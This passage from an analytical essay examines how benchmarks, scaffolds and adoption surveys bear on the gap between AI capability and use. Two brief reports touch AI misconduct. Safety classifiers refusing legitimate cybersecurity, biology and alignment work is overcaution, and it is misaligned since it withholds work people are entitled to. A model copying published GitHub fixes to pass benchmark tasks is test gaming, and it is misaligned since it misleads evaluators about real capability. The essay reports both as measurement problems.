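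With ten requirements per task and 11 tasks, a model that meets 82% of requirements would have about a one in five chance of completing none of the tasks. With 20 requirements per task, the chance would be about four in five. Perfect scores are more common in practice than the table suggests, because requirements are not independent and one misreading of a task can cause several failures at once. Still, the table shows why progress can look slow and then sudden. For an employer who needs every requirement met, a rise from 65% to 82% adds very little, and most of the gain comes between 82% and 97%.

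Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This was a small overhang that Epoch noticed and began to use. Removing the task also means that the finding that no model met the standard on any task partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. If testers drop each task once models learn to do it, the pass rate will stay near zero even as models take over more of the job. Estimating $c$ for Epoch's staff would require restoring the chart task and weighting every task by the hours they spend on it.

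### Broad and narrow samples

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 test, to cover the economy broadly. In July, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that popular models had scored below 25% in the researchers' tests, which spanned more than 50 industries. In September, OpenAI listed scores on the exam of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for its own earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

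Better models can't account for all of that increase. OpenAI's table also lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%, and that model was already in the July results of the Remote Labor Index. Either the Berkeley team's figures did not include Fable 5, or the two groups ran or scored the exam differently. Effort settings are one possible difference, since OpenAI reports each model's best score at any setting. A company that runs a model on its default setting may get worse results.

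SemiAnalysis chose fields differently for GDPx, which it released on November 1. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET's list of occupations is a mistake. They think AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and will become more so, and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2. They left out government and real estate and had 14 specialized data suppliers write 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology, quantitative trading and software engineering.

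The best model on release day, Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Their scores differ by about six tasks, too few to be sure which model is better.

Some of the failures are refusals, because the companies' safety classifiers, programs that block risky requests, sometimes stop legitimate work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those three fields, and say that either ranking could be called correct. The first ranking, which includes them, is more useful for measuring an overhang, because ordinary customers can't use a model for tasks it refuses.

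GDPx also doesn't measure how much of the economy's work models can do. It deliberately leaves out most occupations, and the price argument for doing so is more about $v$, whether using AI pays, than about $c$. An estimate of the gross gap must include every task in proportion to the working time it takes up, even dull tasks that a cheap model could do. The broad sampling that Kan and colleagues criticize is right for that estimate, while their own sampling is better for predicting where an expensive new model will be worth its price.

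### Why the same models look expert on one test and poor on another

GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on Agents' Last Exam, about 21% on the Remote Labor Index and 65% on Epoch's rubrics, but it completed none of Epoch's tasks acceptably. According to OpenAI's announcement, it also scored 98% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems but only 41% on the company's internal data science tasks. The same model produced all these scores, so the differences must come from the tests.

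| Test | Sample | What counts as success | A recent leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Expert graders prefer the work or call it a tie | About 71% (GPT-5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | Evaluators find it at least as good as the professional's | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's own work | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No tasks, though 82% of requirements (Fable 5.2) |
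| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 high-value fields | A correct result, with no partial credit in law and finance | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The rule for turning grades into a score makes the largest difference visible within a single test. When Epoch's graders assessed Fable 5.2, the same work scored 82% with partial credit and zero without it. Kan and colleagues switch law and finance to partial credit in their second ranking because the tasks are so hard that all-or-nothing grading barely separates the models.

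Partial credit can still reflect useful work. If an analyst has to revise a draft anyway, one that meets 82% of the requirements may save hours, and the task ratings in the previous section would count that as exposure. All-or-nothing grading instead measures whether the analyst could stop doing the task. If studies treat these as one quantity, their estimates of $c$ will differ even when their findings about the model's output match.

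Results also depend on the pass mark. The clearest example is Epoch's data center task, where the two Claude models failed by the standard Epoch set for an employee but would have passed by the standard for a contractor. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use a particular professional's work as the pass mark, so passing is easier when the professional did a poor job and harder when they did far more than the client needed.

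Tests also differ greatly in how much help they give models before they start. In GDPval, an expert has already decided what the deliverable should be, collected the files and written the instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models scored higher with more context, more reasoning effort and better scaffolding. The models Epoch tested had to find much of the context themselves, as new employees do. The chatbot in EconEvals lacked the restaurant waiting list, which a GDPval task would normally have included.

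GDPval measures how well models do a task once someone has decided what to make and gathered the material. Those steps are often a large part of a professional's job. If someone takes two hours to prepare a brief for work that would have taken seven, a model with a perfect GDPval score on that task still leaves them with two hours of work, plus any time they spend checking.

Length is another obvious suspect, because a long project has more places to go wrong. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average. A Remote Labor Index project takes about 29, although half of the projects take less than 12. A rough calculation with the autumn 2025 scores shows how much this could explain. If a model has the same chance of a fatal error in every hour's worth of work, a success rate of 48% over seven hours implies that it gets through each hour with a probability of about 90%:

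$$0.9^{7} \approx 0.48, \qquad 0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

At least half of the freelance projects would then have a success rate of 28% or more, which would put the overall automation rate at 14% or higher. The best agent actually scored 2.5%. The assumption of a constant error rate is crude, and tying with an expert isn't the same as avoiding fatal errors, but length on its own seems to leave most of the difference unexplained. (Researchers also measure the effect of length directly, through what they call time horizons.)

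The kind of product probably explains much of the rest. GDPval's tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, and SemiAnalysis thinks they lean toward unusually specific digital work. Many of the freelance projects end in a 3D model, a video or an audio file. An agent in 2025 could write a decent memo, but it had trouble operating a 3D modeling program or noticing that an object looked wrong from behind. Models have since become much better at using ordinary software on a screen. If this explanation is right, it also explains why the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% was so fast, since one new skill would let models complete many more projects.

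GDPval's graders are experts in the occupation, but they will never have to use the reports they grade. Epoch's researchers would have to publish the chart or act on the experiment, so they have more reason to notice a misleading result. They also judge the work partly on house style, so another employer might have accepted some of what they rejected. Epoch's test is useful for learning how models fail, but it had only 11 tasks from one small research organization, so it provides very little evidence of how often they would fail elsewhere.

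Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers often use a model as the judge. OpenAI offers an automated grading service for GDPval's public tasks. Hong's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work is a reason for caution, particularly when testing whether AI matches people. This bias matters less when comparing one model with another, though a judge may still favor answers that resemble its own.

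Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, even though Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. He suggests that Opus 5.5 keeps its edge where a judge evaluates the work, but not where scoring is fully objective. But people also judge the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so that can't be the whole explanation. His experience with the models suggests a better one. He prefers Opus 5.5 for editing and most everyday tasks, and uses Fable 5.2 for work that is long, complex or difficult. A test made mainly of office documents will give more weight to the first kind of work.

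The people who build these tests often want hard tasks. Kan and colleagues call GDPx's difficulty its most notable feature, because a test on which every model scores 90% can't show whether the next one is better. More generally, Hong and colleagues note that many benchmarks measure progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people. A low score on such a test shows that there are valuable tasks that models can't yet do, but not how many.

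Easy grading, by contrast, makes test scores overstate how well models do experts' work. Test builders favor tasks with clear right answers, and companies can train models on such tasks, so scores on them rise faster than performance on work that is hard to grade. Scores of 98% in mathematics and 41% in data science fit this explanation.

### From a win rate to $c$

A win rate is an average over the tasks in a test. Using it as $c$ in the formula for the gross gap requires assuming that the tested tasks represent the untested ones, and for whole jobs they clearly don't. GDPval, for example, doesn't test phone calls, meetings or drawing blood.

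Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accountant spends 40% of the week on the kinds of deliverables in GDPval, and that a model matches an expert on 71% of them. This work contributes 0.4 × 0.71, or about 0.28, to the accountant's average $c$. The test doesn't cover the other 60% of the week, so the average could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.88. Task ratings can narrow that range, but they rely on the guesses that the test was supposed to replace.

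Even for the tested 40%, $c$ can be higher or lower than the win rate. It is higher when a model loses to an expert with 14 years' experience but still produces work the client would accept. It is lower when the model wins only because somebody prepared an unusually complete brief, or when graders who had an hour missed an error that would have been found in use, as could easily have happened with GPT-6 Astra's experiment. Nobody has measured how large these effects are across GDPval's occupations, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

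If win rates show that a model matches experts on most tasks of a certain kind, under blind comparison and with a brief that an ordinary office could write, then low use of AI for those tasks must be due to cost, habit, law, trust or ignorance, not inadequate models. Repeating a fixed test on new models also shows how fast $c$ is changing for the work in the test, even if its level is unclear. On the Remote Labor Index, $c$ changed so fast in 2026 that a figure from January would be nearly useless by December.

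It would also help to know whether models always fail on the same tasks. An automation rate of 41% could mean that Fable 5.2 reliably does 41% of the projects and never manages the others, or that it has a 41% chance on each one. In the first case, a client could learn which projects to hand over and would gain nothing from retrying the rest. In the second, three attempts would produce at least one good result for about 80% of projects, but somebody would have to check all the attempts to find it.

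OpenAI's announcement gives results for repeated attempts at SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had the same 55.9% chance on every task and each attempt had been independent, it would have solved 96% within four. This suggests that most of its failures were on tasks it could not do however often it tried. Accounting and ring design are very different from SRE-Bench, and repeated attempts may help more or less there. But if office work is similar, single-attempt scores understate $c$ only a little, and running today's models more times won't uncover much hidden capability.

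## How much more can be drawn out of an existing model?

Like running a model again, better prompts, tools and scaffolds are forms of elicitation that can raise its score. In recent tests on software work, switching between good scaffolds mostly changed a model's score by a few points, but a poorly suited scaffold could lower it by more than 40 points.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

Suppose that a method $m$ of using a model, such as a certain prompt and set of tools, has a true success rate of $s(m)$ on some kind of task. What the model can do on a budget of $b$ per task is the best success rate among all the methods that cost no more than that:

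$$c(b) = \max_{m:\ \mathrm{cost}(m)\,\le\, b} s(m)$$

Testers try only one or a few methods, so their result may fall far below $c(b)$. It can't exceed $c(b)$ unless they get lucky or make a mistake. The formula also means that $c$ has no definite value until somebody specifies a budget.

In *ReCreate* (2026), one model attempted the same set of software issues with five scaffolds. It solved 147 issues with the best scaffold and 184 with at least one of the five, but only 52 with every one. Testing only the best scaffold would have missed 37 issues the model could solve. Some of those 37 are probably luck, because five scaffolds also give the model five attempts. Running the best scaffold five times would have been a fairer comparison.

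Faulty tests also hide capability. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) checked all 731 public tasks in a popular software engineering test and had to repair or drop 480. In one task, a hidden check required the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to write "Sample.app", so correct work failed.

A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model solved the tasks itself. While the test still allowed internet access, one leading model copied published fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Web access can therefore inflate a score beyond what the model could do in real work, where a newly reported bug has no published fix to copy.

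There are six main ways to raise a score:

- Prompting: the user adds solved examples, or asks the model to reason step by step.
- Tools: the model gets a calculator, a search engine or a browser.
- Scaffolds: software splits up the job, keeps notes and feeds results back to the model.
- More computation per answer: the model reasons for longer before it replies.
- Many attempts with selection: the model writes many answers, and a vote or a checker picks one.
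- Light fine-tuning: developers train the model a little more on a small, specialized set of data.

These methods overlap a good deal. An agent that writes ten versions of a program, runs them all and keeps the one that works uses a scaffold, a tool and selection at once.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation used in training to get the same improvement. There are four steps:

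1. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained with computation $C$.
2. Apply the technique and measure the new score, $p^*$.
3. Estimate the training computation $C'$ that would reach $p^*$ without the technique.
4. Divide: the gain is $C'/C$.

The definition assumes that developers use their training computation as efficiently as possible in both cases. Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results, which often give only a minimum for the gain. For example, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the 175-billion version on a set of language tests when only the smaller one was given solved examples. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so training computation was proportional to size, and the gain was at least 175/6.7, or about 26.

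Where researchers know how scores rise with computation, they can estimate the gain itself. In one mathematics test, 200 times as much training computation added 20 points. A checker that had learned to judge each step of a solution, and not just the final answer, added 8 points. If every doubling of computation adds the same number of points, the gain is

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

Most of the techniques in the paper had gains above 5, and many were above 20.

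| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a checker | Over 26 on math problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
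| An agent that searches, tests and revises | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests; over 67 on math | 10% | Unchanged |

These figures are out of date because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models they sell. An office worker now gets much of the benefit without doing anything extra, so applying the 2023 gains to a 2026 model would count that part twice.

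The unit also has weaknesses. A gain can be huge because the technique is good or because extra training barely helps on that test. One estimate of the gain from combining fine-tuning with majority voting was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of these numbers implausible. They also got much smaller gains for step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models. The gain is undefined if a model can't do a task at all without tools, such as running a laboratory robot, because no amount of training computation would match the improvement. The unit therefore can't measure gains on much of the work that agents now do.

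Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* later applied the measure in experiments on methods of training small models. In those experiments, a gain of 2 means getting the same result with half the computation. This matches the 2023 definition only if a technique helps equally at every scale.

The main problem with using compute-equivalent gain to estimate an overhang is that it can't be converted into work. A gain of 20 in arithmetic might add nothing to $c$ for a medical assistant, while a gain of 2 in reading records could bring several tasks up to the standard a clinic requires. Studies that hold a model fixed and count the tasks it completes are more useful.

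### The same model in different scaffolds

Dan and colleagues ran three models with downloadable weights on 642 corrected software tasks, each in three scaffolds. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points. Inkling, the weakest of the three, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a model succeeded, differences between models 2.7% and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. (The rest mixes luck with tasks that happened to suit one combination, and a single attempt per task can't separate them.)

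Scaffolds may matter more than these results suggest. All three let the model run commands and test its own work, so the study compares decent scaffolds with each other, not with a bare chatbot. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also scored at least 95% in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. The choice of scaffold affected cost much more than scores. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the small units in which models process text) per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

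*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much the same on 50 harder tasks, where models succeeded 38% to 50% of the time. For a given model, the scaffold changed the success rate by at most eight percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. The true factor is probably smaller. By the paper's figures, the scaffold that used the fewest tokens used only about 750 per step with one of the models, which seems too few for an agent that has to reread its instructions and history each time. That scaffold may count tokens differently.

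*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) suggests larger effects in customer service, though from a tiny sample. Three models handled the same 15 requests from simulated retail customers in each of four scaffolds. GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, completed six requests in its worst scaffold and ten in its best. All three models did worst in the same scaffold.

The largest differences appear when one of the scaffolds is a poor fit. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%, when testers replaced a scaffold made for software work with a general one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points higher in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold,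 than in the scaffold supplied with the test, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in the supplied scaffold and 92% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Testing both models only in the supplied scaffold would therefore have badly underestimated GPT-5.4.

The choice of scaffold affects model rankings more for some kinds of work than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different scaffolds agree on which models are best. The agreement coefficient was 0.85 on the harder version of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on a web-browsing test, with a wide margin of error. A web-browsing ranking from one scaffold is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves.

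Products also affect how much of a task people hand over. In June 2026, Anthropic compared its coding agent, Claude Code, with its chat product and Cowork, an agent for office work. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale of how much Claude decided for itself. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. The median session that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

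Better models explain only part of this. Claude Code sessions used Opus, the more capable model family, far more often, but a difference of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used Sonnet. Anthropic did not assign users to products at random, so the people who chose a coding agent may also have been more comfortable delegating. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the overhang persists because people use a model through a product that leads them to supervise every paragraph. The ratings measure autonomy, however, so they don't show whether the blog posts written from one prompt were any good.

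### Elicitation or a new capability?

A scaffold can contribute so much to a result that crediting the model no longer makes sense. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked various models to build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that they left unchanged. The test had 3,900 questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. Each builder could practice on 5% of the questions, with answers, before its scaffold was tested on the full set.

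| Scaffold around GPT-5.4-mini | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Built by GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68% |
| Built by Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort | 86% |
| Built by GPT-5.5 | 88% |
| Designed by people | 94% |

The best single scaffold from GPT-5.5 reached 91%. Qian and colleagues interpret such gains mainly as recovering abilities that the small model, GPT-5.4-mini, already had but used unreliably. Their data make this interpretation doubtful, because many scaffolds answered questions with ordinary code and never consulted the model. In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions. In one run by Opus 4.7, code and fixed rules answered essentially every question and scored 88%. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no part in that result, which measures what Opus 4.7 can program.

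The self-built scaffolds are better evidence of hidden ability. GPT-5.4-mini wrote any code they contained, so the 19-point improvement came from the model itself and the practice questions. Which model built the scaffold matters less for an overhang, because both models are on sale. A company could pay to have GPT-5.5 build the system once and then run it cheaply, so the 91% belongs in $c$ for the two models together.

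Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a general test based on a model's accessible support, which they define as everything the model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Training is elicitation if it makes behavior within that support more reliable, and creation if it brings new behavior within reach. Both can raise a model's score, so a better score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

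Their argument rests on a formula for training that rewards good answers while holding the model close to its original behavior. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $R(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is how tightly training holds the model in place, the ideal result is

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 100 times as often as the right one. The right answer becomes the more likely of the two once its advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Around that level, a small increase takes the model from usually getting the question wrong to usually getting it right, so its score can jump even though it sometimes gave the right answer from the start. But if $p_0$ is zero for the right answer, no reward can raise that answer's probability.

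Repeated attempts can show whether training elicited an ability or created it. An answer with a 1% chance on each try will appear at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time, and if training later makes it common, the training elicited something the model could already do. In only ten tries the answer would appear about 10% of the time, so most testers would miss it and conclude that training had created a new ability. The boundary between the two therefore depends on the number of tries, as Li and Liu accept. Repeated attempts also prove nothing on a question with two possible answers, because random guessing would soon get it right.

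Scaffolds can let a model solve some problems that it can't solve with a quick answer. One example is working out from a map of one-way flights whether any sequence of them leads from Oslo to Lima. With a scaffold, the model only has to look up whether one city has a direct flight to another, while a simple program keeps a list of the cities reached so far and queries the model again. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that this combination can answer the question for every such map. A model of fixed depth that answers after little or no reasoning can't, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. The proof assumes that the number of reasoning steps grows only with the logarithm of the size of the map, so it doesn't apply to models that reason at length.

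Gai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in competition mathematics. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 43.6% when a scaffold called it 85 times per problem and combined the answers. When the same model was trained on transcripts of that process and answered in one pass, its score leveled off at about 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

Li and Liu count tools and search as creating capability when they give the model access to new information or solutions. By that standard, connecting a chatbot to a clinic's calendar creates a capability. An estimate of the overhang should still include it, because the model and the calendar both exist and the clinic could connect them this week. It seems more useful to ask who could apply a technique now, and at what cost. Anyone can write a better prompt, and many companies can pay for light fine-tuning. But if a technique needs a tenth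 of the original training computation, as the fine-tuning on scientific text did, only an AI developer could afford to apply it to a large model. The result is closer to a new model than to an unused ability of the old one.

### Why the gains do not add up

Solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and a checker would together be worth at least 26 × 9 × 26, or about 6,000, times the training computation if their compute-equivalent gains multiplied. Davidson and colleagues doubt that anything like this happens, but they found too little data to measure it. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a follow-up to their paper, also found that researchers need experiments on how techniques combine.

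The obvious reason is that techniques often fix the same mistakes. Suppose a model fails 40% of tasks, and two techniques each correct half of those failures. Using both leaves 20% of tasks failing if they correct the same half, 10% if the overlap is random, and none if they correct different halves.

Some additions lower performance. When the developers of AlphaCode, a 2022 programming system, added six techniques one after another, its success rate went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six lowered the rate slightly, though differences this small may be noise. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a test of the parts of one automatically built scaffold. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, but new instructions on their own lowered the score by 2.3.

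Published gains are also too large when developers tune a scaffold to the test. If they try five equally good scaffolds on 50 tasks and report the best result, luck alone could raise it by up to about eight points. The excess is smaller in practice because all five are run on the same tasks, so chance affects their scores in partly the same way. Choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another solves this. Qian and colleagues nearly did this, and accuracy was only about two points higher on the practice questions than on the full set. But both sets came from the same four tests, so a rule that exploits how those tests phrase their questions would work equally well on both and might be useless elsewhere.

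Gains from fine-tuning can transfer poorly to other work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a model that its developers had fine-tuned for one coding scaffold. When asked to write a missing piece of a program, a different task, the model scored 67 without any scaffold, no better than before fine-tuning. In a scaffold that allowed ten steps it scored 40, and it needed 75 steps to reach 64.

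Later models may also have these gains built in, as the 4-billion-parameter model did in the mathematics experiment. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores for fixing bugs in real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. This comparison is rough because the older and newer models were tested with different sets of scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same five builders for both of its models. Scaffolds added 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini but 11 for Gemini-3.5-flash, the stronger model, which started at 76%. They lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test.

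Absorption doesn't always happen, however. In the 2023 studies, step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, and the smallest models struggled to learn to use tools at all. A new model may make old scaffolds unnecessary but also be good enough to use a scaffold that never worked before. Forecasts of $c$ still shouldn't add the full benefit of better scaffolds to the full benefit of the next model, because the two partly overlap.

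### Stating the effort and the budget

Most published evaluations omit the details a reader needs to judge how close the score came to $c(b)$. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited research papers that evaluated language models. Only 21% of the full texts that tested reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on, and only 18% of all full texts gave the evaluation date. The paper proposes a 13-item checklist to fix this.

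The software tests by Dan and colleagues are a good example of how to report results. They give each score for a named combination of model, effort setting and scaffold, with a margin of error and a limit of 50 minutes per task. The report also shows how much the time limit could matter. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks but had already solved 65 of them, so more time could have added at most 13 tasks, or two points, to its score of 94.9%.

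An estimate of $c$ should include the same details, along with the money or tokens spent per task, any one-time cost of building or training, and the number of attempts. It should also include how many prompts and scaffolds the testers tried, and whether they chose the best one using separate tasks. If a person helped or picked the best answer, the budget should include their time.

Publishing two scores for each model would help in estimating an overhang. One would test the model as an ordinary worker finds it, with default settings and one attempt. The other would use the best method testers could find for, say, $5 and an hour per task. If the scores were 0.40 and 0.55 (invented numbers), people could reach 0.40 with the product they already have, but they wouldn't get the other 0.15 until somebody built a better setup and made it available to them.

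## How much AI is in use at work?

By autumn 2026, about a quarter of US businesses and about half of US employees used AI at work, but people spent only 5 or 6% of their working hours with it. All three figures bear on $u$, how far people already use AI for each task. The first two measure breadth, or how many firms or people use AI at all. The third also reflects intensity, or how much of their work they use it for. If one clerk in an insurance office asks a chatbot a question every other week, the office counts as using AI but leaves nearly all the available capability unused.

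### One economy, five adoption rates

In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms and 2,000 workers, 90 firms have 10 workers each and 10 have 110 each. A manager at every firm fills in a government form, and 20 of the small firms and five of the large ones report using AI. Half of all workers have used AI for their job this year, including some whose managers reported no use, and 16% of all workers use it every day. Daily users use it for two hours of an eight-hour day, and the other users for an average of 1% of their working time.

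| What somebody counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that report using AI | 25% |
| Workers employed by those firms | 38% |
| Workers who have used AI this year | 50% |
| Workers who use AI every day | 16% |
| Working hours spent using AI | 4% |

All five results are correct, and any of the first four could appear in a headline as the adoption rate. Occasional users, who are 34% of workers, make up most of the 50% but add only 0.3 percentage points to the share of hours.

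According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, which summarizes a Census working paper, 18% of US firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The weighted figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI.

### Asking firms and asking workers

The broadest survey of AI use by firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers all US businesses with employees except farms (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data*, 2026). The Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a pool of 1.2 million, so each one gets the survey every 12 weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). It asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. The share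 that had was 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods and services. The rate on that question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The reported rate jumped to about 18% when the Bureau broadened the question, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled within weeks. The Bureau has since reworded the question again, so the newest figures also need care when compared with earlier ones.

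Gallup, the polling company, asks employees how often they use AI in their role. It recruits its panel by random sampling and surveys adults who work for US organizations. In August 2026, 53% used AI at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. In the February round, which surveyed 23,717 employees, the three rates were 50%, 28% and 13%, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

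Someone who uses AI to write one self-assessment a year might well count toward the 53%. The share who use AI daily is a better measure of intensity, although daily use can mean anything from two minutes to most of the day. That share is 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup lists.

Gallup found that 49% of employees say their organization has integrated AI, but its page then restates this as 49% of US organizations, which confuses workers with firms. The Census figure of about 25% is a share of organizations. Both figures can be right because firms that use AI tend to be large employers. In October, the Census rate was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 workers, as Willison shows, and 23.8% among firms with 20 to 49.

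Surveys of executives give even higher rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms actively use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Differences between countries can't explain all of the gap with the Census figures, because surveys within the United States also give different rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them at the end of 2025. About 18% of firms and 41% of workers used AI, and the survey of senior leaders gave a much higher rate than either.

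The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They also ask how much time people spend using it.

| Survey | Who answers | What they report | Period | Sample | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
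| Census Bureau | Businesses with employees | AI use in any business function | Past two weeks | 200,000 contacted every two weeks | 24.6% |
| Gallup | Employees aged 18 and over | How often they use AI in their role | None fixed | 23,717 in February 2026 | 53% a few times a year, 16% daily |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries | Whether the firm actively uses AI | Present use | Nearly 6,000 | 69% |
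| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI use for their job | None fixed | About 5,000 adults, including people without jobs | 40.5% |

### From an adoption rate to working hours

In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives two further figures for that quarter: 39.2% of workers had used it in the past week, and people used it during 6.3% of all working hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of users' time that they spend with AI:

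$$\frac{0.063}{0.392} \approx 0.16$$

Weekly users spend an average of about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week with AI. Out of every 100 workers, 45 use AI for their job and 39 use it in a given week, but their combined time with it equals the working time of about six people, roughly a seventh of the 45 who use it.

The 6.3% is a rough estimate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) bases it on workers' answers about their AI use. Those who used AI in the previous week say whether they did so on one workday, more than one or every workday. They also say whether they actively used it on those days for under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or longer. These answers give a lowest and a highest possible number of hours, and the estimate uses the midpoint. People who didn't use AI count as zero.

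Suppose someone worked five eight-hour days, used AI on more than one of them but not all, and chose "1 to 4 hours" for their use on each of those days. Their total could be anywhere from two hours (two days of one hour) to 16 (four days of four hours). The midpoint is nine hours, or 23% of the working week. If short sessions are more common than long ones within each bracket, as seems likely, midpoints overstate use.

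Estimates for single occupations are also noisy. In business and financial jobs, the share of work hours involving AI fell from 4.7% in late 2024 to 2.4% the next quarter, then rose to 5.2% the quarter after. Those swings are too abrupt to reflect real changes in use. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 8.4%.

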